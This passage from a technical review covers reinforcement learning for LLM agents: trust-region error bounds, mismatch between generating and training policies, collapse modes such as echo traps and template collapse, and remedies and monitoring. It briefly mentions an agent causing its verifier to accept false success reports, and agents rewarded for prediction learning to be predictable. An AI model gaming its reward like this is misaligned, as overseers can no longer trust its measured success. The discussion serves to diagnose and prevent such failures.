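Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show how the error builds up. Let $\epsilon$ now be the largest total variation between the two policies at any token. By token $t$, small differences at all the earlier tokens may have changed the distribution of contexts by as much as $(t-1)\epsilon$. The new policy's choices at that token add another factor of $\epsilon$, and the error there is at most $4\epsilon \times (t-1)\epsilon$. Adding this up over all tokens gives

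$$|\text{error}| \le 2T(T-1)\,\epsilon^2 \le T(T-1)\,\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at any token. KL divergence is another measure of the distance between two policies, the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. When $\delta = 0.0001$, at most 0.7 percent of the probability moves at any token. With 4,096 tokens, the bound is then 1,677, even though the reward can't exceed 1.

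Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds. KL divergence adds up from token to token, but total variation grows at most with its square root, so the contexts drift apart more slowly than the classical argument assumes. This replaces $T^2$ with $T^{3/2}$:

$$|\text{error}| \le \tfrac{4}{3}\,T^{3/2}\,\delta$$

Their other bounds grow only in proportion to $T$, but also depend on how much the distributions of complete responses differ:

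| Bound | Growth with length | Largest error at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | $T^2$ | 1,677 |
| Square-root drift | $T^{3/2}$ | 35.0 |
| Using the KL divergence of complete responses (0.01) | $T$ | 8.2 |
| Using their total variation (0.05) | $T$ | 4.1 |

Li and colleagues describe their guarantees as the first non-vacuous ones for long tasks. Their best bound, 4.1, is 409 times smaller than the classical one, but it still guarantees nothing when the reward lies between 0 and 1. If the distributions of complete responses differ by 0.05 in total variation, as the last row assumes, the expected reward can change by at most 0.05, and an error bound of 4.1 is too large to show whether that change is a gain or a loss.

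The $T^{3/2}$ formula also shows what a useful guarantee would take. For the error to stay below 0.1, the divergence at every token has to stay below these limits:

| Tokens written by the model | Largest KL divergence at any token | Largest share of probability that may move (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4 in a million | 0.11 |
| 4,096 | 2.9 in 10 million | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 2.4 in a billion | 0.003 |

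Even an error of 0.1 is large for one update, because the predicted gain would have to exceed ten percentage points.

### Two policies that should be identical

The policy that generates the rollouts usually differs from the one being trained even before the first update. Li and colleagues list three causes:

- **Numerics.** One program generates text quickly and another computes gradients. They add numbers in different orders and at different precision, and computer arithmetic gives slightly different sums when the order changes.
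- **Expert routing.** Many large models send each token through a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny numerical difference can change which experts a token goes to, and its probability can then jump from 0.001 to 0.9.
- **Stale copies.** Some rollouts come from an older version of the model, as in UI-TARS-2 and ComputerRL.

Agents add a fourth cause, the difference between shortened and full histories, which RTPO removes. Li and colleagues, the separate team that developed RTPO, point out that this difference makes the ratio in the surrogate compare answers to two different prompts. The mismatch grows in later turns, as the agent's context omits more of the history.

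*AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a training system for agents that prevents several of these differences. The system records which experts processed each token and uses the same ones in training. It turns off the common setting that stops a model from sampling unlikely tokens, because the training code assumes that any token can be sampled. It also passes the model's output tokens directly into the next turn, because converting them to text and back could split the same words into different tokens.

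Developers can also correct for the remaining mismatch. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the ratio into two factors, one for the updates made since the rollout and one for the difference between the training and inference programs. PPO's clipping handles the first, and the paper focuses on correcting the second. But correcting a token's probability doesn't correct for how likely the agent was to reach the context in which it chose that token.

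An exact correction multiplies the ratios of all the tokens up to that point. *EPIC* (2026) proves that the surrogate then equals the true improvement, so no penalty for visiting different states is needed. The correction removes a systematic error, but the product is noisy, which makes the result much harder to estimate from a limited number of rollouts. If each token's ratio is typically off by 1 percent in a random direction, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.9 after 4,096 tokens and about 24 after 100,000. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same product, finds it too unstable to use directly, and adds variance control and clipping limits that depend on length.

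### Why clipping tokens isn't enough

PPO's clipping looks like a limit on the distance between policies, but it still applies the full correction when an action has a negative advantage and its probability has risen. If a change of experts, rather than training, raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.9, the ratio is 900, and a token in a failed jacket exchange gets a weight of −522 instead of −0.58. (Li and colleagues' own example has the two probabilities the other way round, which would give a ratio of 1/900.)

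Ignoring such tokens prevents the huge update but doesn't restore the guarantee. The error bound depends on how far apart the two policies are, and leaving a token out of the loss doesn't bring them closer. Keeping the average divergence low isn't enough either. A page that the agent almost never reaches, like the damaged search results page in the example, adds almost nothing to the average, even if the policies behave completely differently there.

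Li and colleagues therefore accept or reject whole rollouts, a method they call Trust Region Masking:

1. During the rollout, store the probability of every possible next token at each position.
2. Run the same text through the model being trained and calculate the KL divergence at each position.
3. Keep the rollout if the largest divergence is no more than a threshold $\delta$. Otherwise, give it no weight in the update.
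4. Divide the sum of the remaining updates by the total number of rollouts, including the rejected ones.

The guarantee requires the divergence to stay below $\delta$ in every context the agent could reach, including those missing from the batch. If that condition holds, the mask rejects no rollouts and has no effect. A rejected rollout shows that the condition has failed, so the error bound no longer applies. Masking therefore can't create the guarantee, but it keeps the most distorted rollouts out of the update.

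They recommend monitoring whether the acceptance rate stays above 70 percent. By their argument, a single rejected rollout proves that the condition fails, so this figure is a rule of thumb for healthy training, not a test of the guarantee. They also derive a bound that doesn't need the condition, but it subtracts the share of rejected rollouts from the predicted gain. With 30 percent rejected, guaranteeing improvement would require a predicted gain of more than 30 percentage points, before counting the other penalties.

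Long rollouts are also more likely to fail the test. If one token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold, 96 percent of rollouts with 4,096 tokens pass, but only 37 percent of those with 100,000 do. The agent would then learn mostly from short tasks. Li and colleagues propose variants that average the differences over the rollout, but these have a weaker guarantee.

The experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with GRPO. With PPO's clipping, the gap between the two programs' probabilities grew and the score fell, while with masking the gap stayed small and the score kept improving. This is good evidence that masking stabilizes training on single long answers, but the theorem can't explain why, because the masking threshold of 0.05 was about 170,000 times too loose to guarantee an error below 0.1 at 4,096 tokens. The experiment also didn't test agents, whose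 rollouts have more tokens and more sources of mismatch.

### Limiting the divergence itself

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes DPPO, which keeps PPO's token-by-token approach but measures how much probability has moved instead of the ratio of new to old probability. Suppose a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio is 100, so PPO stops the update, although only 1 percent of the probability has moved. If another token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, just inside PPO's usual limit, although 19 percent has moved. DPPO blocks a token's update when the old and new policies are too far apart at that position and the update would push them further. Storing the probability of every possible token at each position takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses only the change in probability of the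 token the model wrote.

They also derive a bound based on average divergence. If $\xi$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, and $\bar D$ is the total variation added up over a rollout's tokens and averaged over rollouts, then

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \ge L(\pi') - 4\xi\bar D$$

This bound has no factor of $T^2$ and doesn't depend on the worst context, but it can never guarantee an improvement. Moving a share $D$ of the probability at one token can raise the surrogate by at most $2\xi D$, so the predicted gain is at most $2\xi\bar D$. The penalty is twice that, so the right-hand side is never above zero. Like the result for TRPO's average limit, the bound can only cap the loss from an update.

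The experiments support DPPO better than the bound does. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach a score of 100 percent. Methods with no limit on divergence collapsed even at a very low learning rate. DPPO also collapsed when it measured divergence from probabilities recalculated by the training program instead of the original probabilities that generated the rollouts. With the original probabilities, it stayed stable and scored close to 100 percent. *AgentOmnia* also measures changes from the policy that generated the rollouts.

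A very small share of updates seemed to cause the collapses. At most 0.5 percent of updates involved a token from a failed answer whose probability had fallen by more than 0.5, and blocking only those updates stabilized an otherwise unprotected method. Qi and colleagues left out single tokens and kept the rest, so their result counts against Li and colleagues' view that a single bad token compromises the whole rollout, at least as practical advice.

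Neither DPPO nor PPO accounts for where in the rollout a change occurs. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for stricter limits on early tokens, because all later tokens depend on them, and for a limit on the total change so far. This should suit agents, since a different first click can lead to a different set of pages. However, a strict early limit would also slow learning where the agent most needs to change its behavior.

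*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) places these methods in one framework, GPPO. Each method combines a measure of divergence with a way of estimating it from the sampled token. PPO and DPPO both use total variation, but PPO estimates it only from the token's probability ratio, while DPPO uses the change in the token's probability. The paper's best combination uses KL divergence and weights each token's contribution by its original probability, so rare tokens can change a lot. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 41.5 percent on four mathematics contests, compared with 39.0 for DPPO and 27.7 for GRPO. On four sets of programming problems, the averages were 59.7, 53.8 and 52.4 percent, respectively.

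Cai and colleagues also prove a monotonic improvement theorem, but it doesn't cover the algorithm they tested. The theorem keeps the discounted form, so its penalty is infinite at $\gamma = 1$. It also limits the largest divergence in any state, whereas the algorithm checks only an estimate at the tokens the model sampled. Their best combination allows every token's probability to change at least as much as GRPO's clipping does. Its success is therefore evidence for limits that better fit the shape of the policy, not for the tiny steps the theorem requires.

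### What a guarantee would cover

Even if a developer could satisfy the conditions of one of these theorems, the guarantee would apply only to expected reward, as the verifier measures it, on the training tasks.

An expected value is hard to check from a limited number of rollouts. Confirming a rise in success rate from 50 to 51 percent at two standard errors would take about 20,000 rollouts from both the old and new policies, or 40,000 in total. The average can also rise while the agent gets worse at some tasks, as long as it gains more on others.

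Steady improvement can also be extremely slow. Kakade and Langford give a two-state example in which training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps. The agent first learns to stay in the state with the smaller reward. The share of time it spends in the better state falls from 20 percent to as little as one part in 10 million, and the reward barely changes for a very long time.

If the agent can cause the verifier to make mistakes, such as accepting false reports of success, measured reward can improve monotonically while real success steadily declines. Even with a perfect verifier, the guarantee doesn't extend to new tasks. Cao and colleagues' desktop agent barely improved on new tasks even though its training reward rose.

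## Why training declines, and what keeps it improving

No theorem guarantees improvement at the step sizes developers use, so they have to monitor each training run. Success on new tasks often rises, levels off and then falls. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a run in which a 3-billion-parameter model learned to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. Its accuracy rose at first, then dropped below that of a comparison model that could not run code. The model still ran code about as often as before, but more of its code failed to execute.

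Other runs collapse within a few updates. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter coding agent's average training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 over 29 recorded steps, while its reward on separate tasks fell from 0.230 to 0.014. Overfitting can't explain this decline, because an agent that had memorized its training tasks would have kept a high training reward.

### Attempts that all look alike

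*RAGEN* (2025), an early study of reinforcement learning over many turns, named one pattern of decline the echo trap. The agent repeats reasoning that earned reward before, until the attempts in a group hardly differ. Because near-identical attempts get near-identical scores, the variation in reward drops sharply. The gradient also spikes, possibly in part because advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight attempts get the same score and one differs, that one gets an advantage of +2.65 or −2.65. RAGEN's remedy, StarPO-S, filters the rollouts, adds a critic and includes measures to stabilize the gradient.

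An agent can get stuck producing nearly identical attempts at a task. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this happened to a 30-billion-parameter research agent after one oversized update. The four attempts at each task all had zero advantage, and the gradient shrank from about 0.15 to 0.003. For the next 50 steps, only the penalty for moving away from the reference model changed the policy.

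Du, Xue and colleagues, in *Escaping the Echo Trap*, found a similar loop in models that revise their own answers over several turns. Copying an earlier reflection preserves the reward, and once training has reinforced the copying, the model stops trying new strategies. They attribute the loop to imprecise credit assignment.

Repetition can also occur within a single turn. *C3* (2026) reports that the success rate of an agent trained using PPO with step rewards fell from 69.0 to 11.2 percent on 500 WebShop tasks late in training. The agent searched about as often as before, but its final block of reasoning repeated itself until it hit the length limit. With the paper's own method, which corrects the credit instead of adding to the reward, success fell only from 66.2 to 60.8 percent over the same period.

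### Reasoning that ignores the task

An agent's attempts can also look varied while its reasoning has stopped depending on the task. Before every action it might write some version of "I should check the options carefully", whether the customer wants to exchange a jacket or return shoes. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. If $X$ is the context the agent has read and $Z$ its reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

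$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X)$$

The first part, the mutual information $I(X;Z)$, measures how much information the reasoning carries about the context. The second part, $H(Z \mid X)$, measures how much the reasoning varies within one context, and this is what developers measure when they track entropy. The mutual information can fall to zero while this entropy stays high.

To estimate it, they calculate the probability the model assigns to each piece of reasoning after each of the $P$ prompts in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the task, the prompt that produced it should usually give the highest probability. If the reasoning is a template, that prompt ranks first only by chance, $1/P$ of the time, which is 12.5 percent with 8 prompts and 1.6 percent with 64. In their experiments, the share of reasoning matched to the right prompt fell before the success rate did, while entropy stayed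 high. Across runs with different settings, the best version of the measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy.

A correlation of 0.39 is modest, and one experiment found the opposite pattern. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, keeping only the highest- and lowest-scoring rollouts for each prompt raised success from 12.9 to 16.8 percent, even though the mutual information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20. Mutual information can help detect problems, but success still has to be tested directly.

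Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to prompts on which all attempts earn nearly the same reward. On these prompts the task's gradient is weak, but the penalty for leaving the reference model and the entropy bonus keep their usual strength, and neither depends on whether the reasoning fits the task. To prevent this, they rank prompts by reward variance and train only on the top ones, enough to account for, say, 90 percent of the total variance. If rewards are 0 or 1, a prompt with four successes in eight attempts ranks highest, and prompts on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails drop out.

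To test the idea, they trained four copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, each using only a quarter of the prompts:

| Prompts used, by variance of reward | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 21.1 |
| Second quarter | 19.5 |
| Third quarter | 10.7 |
| Lowest quarter | 11.0 |

This is good evidence that agents learn more from prompts with varied rewards. The evidence that the penalties remove the link to the task is weaker, because changing the strength of the penalties altered entropy more than it altered mutual information.

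With PPO and the same model, filtering raised the best success rate from 12.9 to 28.9 percent on Sokoban and from 67.0 to 77.9 percent on FrozenLake, a navigation game with slippery ice. It added almost nothing on two arithmetic tasks where the model already scored above 90 percent. In one comparison, filtering also shortened each update by 26 to 41 percent because fewer groups entered the gradient calculation. Filtering failed when all prompts had similar variances, because it then discarded useful data. In one such setting on FrozenLake, success fell by 5 points. Filtering also lost its advantage when chance determined most of the agent's moves, because the variance then measured luck.

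### Tool calls that fall apart

An agent can lose the syntax of its tool calls while keeping the ability to do the task. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on 300 multi-turn problems from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. At first, the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced proper calls and replies. Then fragments of tool-call markup appeared in ordinary sentences. Eventually, almost every output was just the marker that opens a tool call followed by the marker that ends the turn. Training had raised the probability of these control tokens until the model produced almost nothing else.

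Results on ACEBench, another set of function-calling problems, also suggest that the collapsed model kept its ability. It scored 0 when it had to use the format from training, compared with 31.6 percent for the untrained model. In a different format, it scored 24.8 percent, close to the untrained model's 26.0 percent.

Hao and colleagues compared several ways of combining reinforcement learning with supervised training on correct examples. One method finished the supervised training before reinforcement learning began. Another alternated the two, as Entropulse does, and took its supervised examples from correct solutions to problems on which every attempt had failed. A variation of the alternating method also trained the model on written comments about the strengths and mistakes of its own attempts.

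| Training | 1.5B model on BFCL (%) | 1.7B model on BFCL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| GRPO alone | 0 | 1.5 |
| Supervised training first, then reinforcement learning | 17.3 | 0 |
| Alternating, with correct solutions | 20.0 | 23.3 |
| Alternating, with solutions and comments | 25.8 | 19.5 |

Doing supervised training first prevented the smaller model from collapsing but only delayed the larger one's collapse. Alternating worked for both, but the extra supervision preserved the smaller model's ability to use the training format while damaging its ability to use others. In ACEBench's unfamiliar format, that model scored 8.8 percent after alternating with solutions and 12.0 percent when comments were added, both less than half its score before training.

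Developers can also penalize format errors directly. *DualSQL* (2026), which trains agents to write database queries, stops a rollout at its first format error, because continuing could teach the agent that such errors are harmless as long as the final answer is right. It applies the penalty only to the turn with the error and leaves the earlier turns out of the loss, so that sound turns aren't punished.

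### How training turns against tool calls

*When Credit Turns Against Tools*, from November 2026, traces the decline in its code-running agent to the way credit adds up over tool calls. It studies a version of GRPO that computes advantages over all the turns in a group, as ComputerRL does. Let $M$ be the number of turns in a group with both successes and failures, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the reward over those turns, and $N$ the number of tokens the model generated. If successful rollouts contain $\bar m^+$ tool-call tokens per turn on average and failed ones $\bar m^-$, the total credit for tool calls is

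$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\,\big(\bar m^{+} - \bar m^{-}\big)$$

Advantages sum to zero over all turns, so the turns in successful rollouts have a total advantage of $+M\sigma$ and those in failed rollouts have $-M\sigma$. Multiplying each total by the corresponding tool tokens per turn gives the formula. The total credit is therefore negative exactly when failed rollouts contain more tool tokens per turn than successful ones, however many rollouts succeed.

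Suppose an agent answers a question about a shop's orders by writing database queries, and three of four attempts succeed. Each success takes 4 turns, and the failure takes 8 turns with longer queries:

| | Three successes | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 12 | 8 |
| Tool tokens per turn | 20 | 30 |
| Tool tokens in total | 240 | 240 |
| Advantage of each token | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| Total tool credit | +196 | −294 |

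The sum is −98 before dividing by $N$, even though most attempts succeeded. Ordinary GRPO compares whole rollouts, so the same algebra gives a condition on the number of tool tokens per rollout. The failure has 240 tool tokens and each success has 80, so the sum is −277.

Length weighting can make the imbalance worse. Many training programs average the loss over all tokens in a batch, so a long rollout counts more than a short one. In the example, if every turn has 100 tokens in total, the average tool credit per token is −0.049 with length weighting and +0.031 when each rollout counts equally. In the paper's experiments, length weighting turned positive tool credit negative in 73.6 percent of batches.

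Retries contribute to the same problem. When a tool call fails, the agent usually tries again on the next turn, which makes the rollout longer. Retries were more common in rollouts that ended in failure, so a call that fixed an error often received negative credit along with the call that caused it.

The paper's method, TACA, makes three corrections:

1. If the average advantage of the tool-call tokens in a group is negative, it adds the same amount to each of them to bring the average up to zero. In the example, it adds 0.20, which gives +1.02 in the successes and −1.02 in the failure.
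2. It compares attempts that used a tool with attempts that answered directly. If the tool users did better, the token that opens a tool call gets extra credit. If they did worse, it loses credit. The adjustment is smaller when either group has few attempts.
3. It stores tool calls from successful rollouts and keeps training the model to reproduce them.

The first correction favors calling a tool over answering directly because, unlike a baseline, it changes the credit only for tool calls. The second correction can offset this bias where direct answers earn more reward.

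With TACA instead of the turn-level GRPO, average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems rose 4.61 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 28.63 to 33.24 percent, and 3.61 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, from 39.90 to 43.51 percent. Removing any one of the corrections lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 2.7 to 3.0 points. This is better evidence than the negative totals alone, because the agent in the original decline was still calling its tool. On WebShop, the smaller model reached 67.2 percent, compared with 56.8 for GRPO, but Feng and colleagues' better version of GiGPO had already reached 67.4 percent at the same size.

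### Failed rollouts that spoil successful ones

When an agent tries to exchange a jacket, its failed and successful attempts share most of their text, so an update that makes a failed attempt less likely can make a successful one less likely too. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, found this effect on ALFWorld and WebShop. Entropy fell while the agent learned the required format, then surged as updates against failed rollouts also made valid ones less likely. During the surges, the agent repeated more sentences and picked product attributes that weren't on the page. The surges also made its attempts more varied, which weakened the effect until the attempts became similar again and the cycle restarted.

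SEAL is a remedy that adds a term to the loss to keep the model's internal representations of successes and failures apart. A Llama model whose success rate had collapsed to zero under GRPO reached 79.7 percent with SEAL. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that hadn't collapsed gained about 3 points.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a related diagnosis in *ARLArena* by changing one part of training at a time. They first gave a 4-billion-parameter model supervised practice and a penalty for format errors, so that all methods started from the same stable point. Two methods with loose clipping, CISPO and SAPO, learned quickly and then collapsed around step 130. In the collapsing SAPO run they examined, most of the out-of-range tokens came from outputs with negative advantages whose probability had already fallen far. Excluding such outputs from the update raised the success rate on ALFWorld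 from 25.2 to 76.9 percent for SAPO and from 54.4 to 78.9 percent for CISPO. Qi and colleagues had traced collapses in mathematics training to the same kind of update.

The paper's combined method, SAMPO, uses GSPO's sequence-level clipping, which limits the average change over a whole output. It also compares turns taken from the same page, as GiGPO does, and replaces groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail.

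| Method | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) | Sokoban (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.4 | 57.7 | 83.9 |
| GRPO with filter | 49.6 | 46.2 | 82.4 |
| GSPO | 78.6 | 72.5 | 82.2 |
| GiGPO | 81.1 | 56.6 | 82.7 |
| GiGPO with filter | 60.6 | 76.8 | 86.2 |
| SAMPO | 92.7 | 77.7 | 88.9 |

The evidence for sequence-level clipping is strong on ALFWorld and WebShop, but the evidence for filtering is mixed. Filtering hurt plain GRPO on all three tasks. It helped GiGPO on WebShop but lowered its ALFWorld score by 20 points. Wang and colleagues explain that early groups often fail because of format errors. The format penalty still gives the attempts in those groups different rewards, so discarding them removes training signal about format. SAMPO's lead on WebShop is also uncertain, because the paper reports its score as 74.1 percent in one place and 77.7 percent in another.

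Limiting entropy can also prevent collapse. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) removed updates that would raise entropy, and training stayed stable in all four combinations of model and data. When it also removed updates that would lower entropy, training collapsed sooner. These experiments weren't specific to agents. Entropy can also fall too early. This happened to the research agents in *Long-MDR* (2026), and their reward stopped rising. The paper's remedy is to return to the last checkpoint before the fall, then continue with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. Applying that bonus from the start could disturb early learning, when the agent already explores enough.

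### Cutting short unproductive exploration

*T2PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with ARLArena, attributes instability to wasted exploration. The researchers observed agents that kept reasoning after they had stopped learning anything, or repeated much the same turn with little chance of recovering. Their system combines two measures of the model's uncertainty, the entropy of its next token and its confidence in the most likely tokens, into one signal. When the signal has barely changed over a stretch of reasoning, the system forces the model to stop reasoning and act. When the signal's average over a turn is almost the same as for the previous turn, the system discards the output and samples another. The signal comes from the output alone, so the system can make this check before the action reaches the environment.

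They repeated training with three random seeds for the environment, which few of the other studies did. The table gives mean success rates with a 4-billion-parameter model and the spread they report:

| Method | WebShop (%) | ALFWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.6 ± 4.1 | 77.4 ± 0.6 |
| GiGPO | 73.8 ± 3.0 | 80.5 ± 2.4 |
| GiGPO with filter | 74.0 ± 8.2 | 80.9 ± 1.4 |
| T²PO | 81.6 ± 0.4 | 90.2 ± 1.4 |

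On ALFWorld, T²PO's lead is well outside this spread. On WebShop, it leads filtered GiGPO by 7.6 points, which is slightly less than filtered GiGPO's spread, although T²PO's own results barely varied. With an 8-billion-parameter model, its lead over filtered GiGPO shrank to about 4 points on WebShop and 3 on ALFWorld, both smaller than filtered GiGPO's spread.

On WebShop, replacing T²PO's two controls with a fixed limit on reasoning length gave 79.2 percent, only 2.4 points below T²PO. Much of the benefit may therefore come from shorter reasoning rather than from the uncertainty signal.

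SAMPO's 92.7 percent on ALFWorld can't be compared directly with T²PO's 90.2 percent, because the two papers used different set-ups. With models of the same size, plain GRPO scored 62.4 percent in one paper and 77.4 percent in the other. That 15-point difference is larger than the 2.5-point difference between SAMPO and T²PO.

### Choosing tasks the agent sometimes completes

A curriculum is meant to avoid uninformative groups, which filters discard only after the agent has spent time producing them. With eight attempts per task, 99 percent of groups contain both successes and failures when the success rate is 50 percent, but only 57 percent do when it is 10 or 90 percent. A good set of tasks therefore has to change as the agent improves.

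Several systems for GUI agents adjust their training tasks based on the agent's results. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that keeps a running estimate of the agent's success rate on each task and uses it to choose the next tasks. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), describes a method for phone agents that temporarily sets aside tasks the agent persistently fails, as well as WebRL, which uses easier versions of failed tasks. Setting tasks aside saves rollouts, but the agent learns nothing about them until they return. An easier version can give the agent a first success.

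*Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) instead changes where a rollout begins. If the agent can reliably find the right order but often picks the wrong size, replaying the login and the search wastes most of each attempt. The method saves the interface at intermediate points and starts training at the uncertain decisions, without requiring the agent to finish the task. It then gradually lengthens the rollouts. Like other branching methods, it needs an environment that the developer can restore.

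### Which remedies have faced real interfaces

Most of these remedies have been tested only on small models in text environments:

| Remedy | Model size (billions of parameters) | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| RAGEN-2's filter | 0.5 to 7, with one run at 14 | Puzzles, mathematics, WebShop, code |
| Alternating supervision (Hao and colleagues) | 1.5 and 1.7 | Function calls |
| TACA | 1 to 7 | Mathematics, code, WebShop |
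| SEAL | 3 and 7 | ALFWorld, WebShop |
| SAMPO | 4 and 8 | ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban |
| T²PO | 4 and 8 | ALFWorld, WebShop, search |
| Entropulse | 9 and 14 | OSWorld |

Entropulse is the only remedy in the table with results from a real desktop. RAGEN-2's filter also worked with a model that received images, but the images showed simple grid games. Li and colleagues designed RTPO partly to stabilize training over many turns, and tested it on an 8-billion-parameter model with a calculator and a search engine. The evidence from models above 30 billion parameters comes from UI-TARS-2, which used a pretrained critic, and SkyRL-Agent, which used better tools. Neither project tested the remedies in the table.

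Larger models can also collapse, as the two 30-billion-parameter runs showed. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) rewarded agents of three sizes for accurate predictions. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, collapsed first, at step 30. But the 8-billion-parameter agent collapsed at step 65, before the 4-billion-parameter one at step 85. The paper attributes this to stronger models learning faster both how to do the task and how to be predictable.

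### What to monitor

The most important measurement is success on tasks kept out of training, preferably judged by something other than the training reward. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, the average training reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66 over successive rounds while the agent's scores on outside tests collapsed. Verma's handbook mentions a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps as accuracy fell. When this happens, Verma first checks each component of the reward separately and audits what the agent does.

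The test has to be large enough to detect a decline. At a success rate of 50 percent, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 tasks and about 2 with 500. In one of Verma's comparisons, the ranking on 36 samples changed when the test grew to 500.

Other measurements help to find the cause, and sometimes give earlier warning:

- **Mixed groups.** In LEGO-RL's collapsed run, two of the last three batches had no group with both successes and failures.
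- **Turns and output length.** An average close to one turn means that the agent has stopped working on the task. Reasoning became shorter in RAGEN-2's runs and longer in the WebShop collapse that *C3* describes, so a sharp change in either direction deserves a look.
- **Tool calls that execute.** Both the share of rollouts that use a tool and the share of calls that run matter. In TACA's experiments, a competing method's training accuracy rose while it increasingly answered without tools.
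- **Likelihood of the agent's own actions.** *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) recommends tracking this because it starts to fall before entropy surges and probability ratios spike.
- **Agreement between the generating and training programs.** In LEGO-RL's run, this fell below 0.95 at step 21. Learning had already stopped at step 17, so here it confirmed the problem instead of predicting it.

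A fall in entropy can mean that the agent has become competent or that it has stopped exploring, so entropy is more informative when combined with other measurements. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* raises an alarm when entropy has fallen, predictions are at least 95 percent accurate and rollouts run to nearly their maximum length. This rule detected three collapses that weren't used to set its thresholds, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. However, it is specific to agents rewarded for prediction, and 13 steps leave little time to react. With regular checkpoints, a developer who notices the decline late can still return to a version from before it began.
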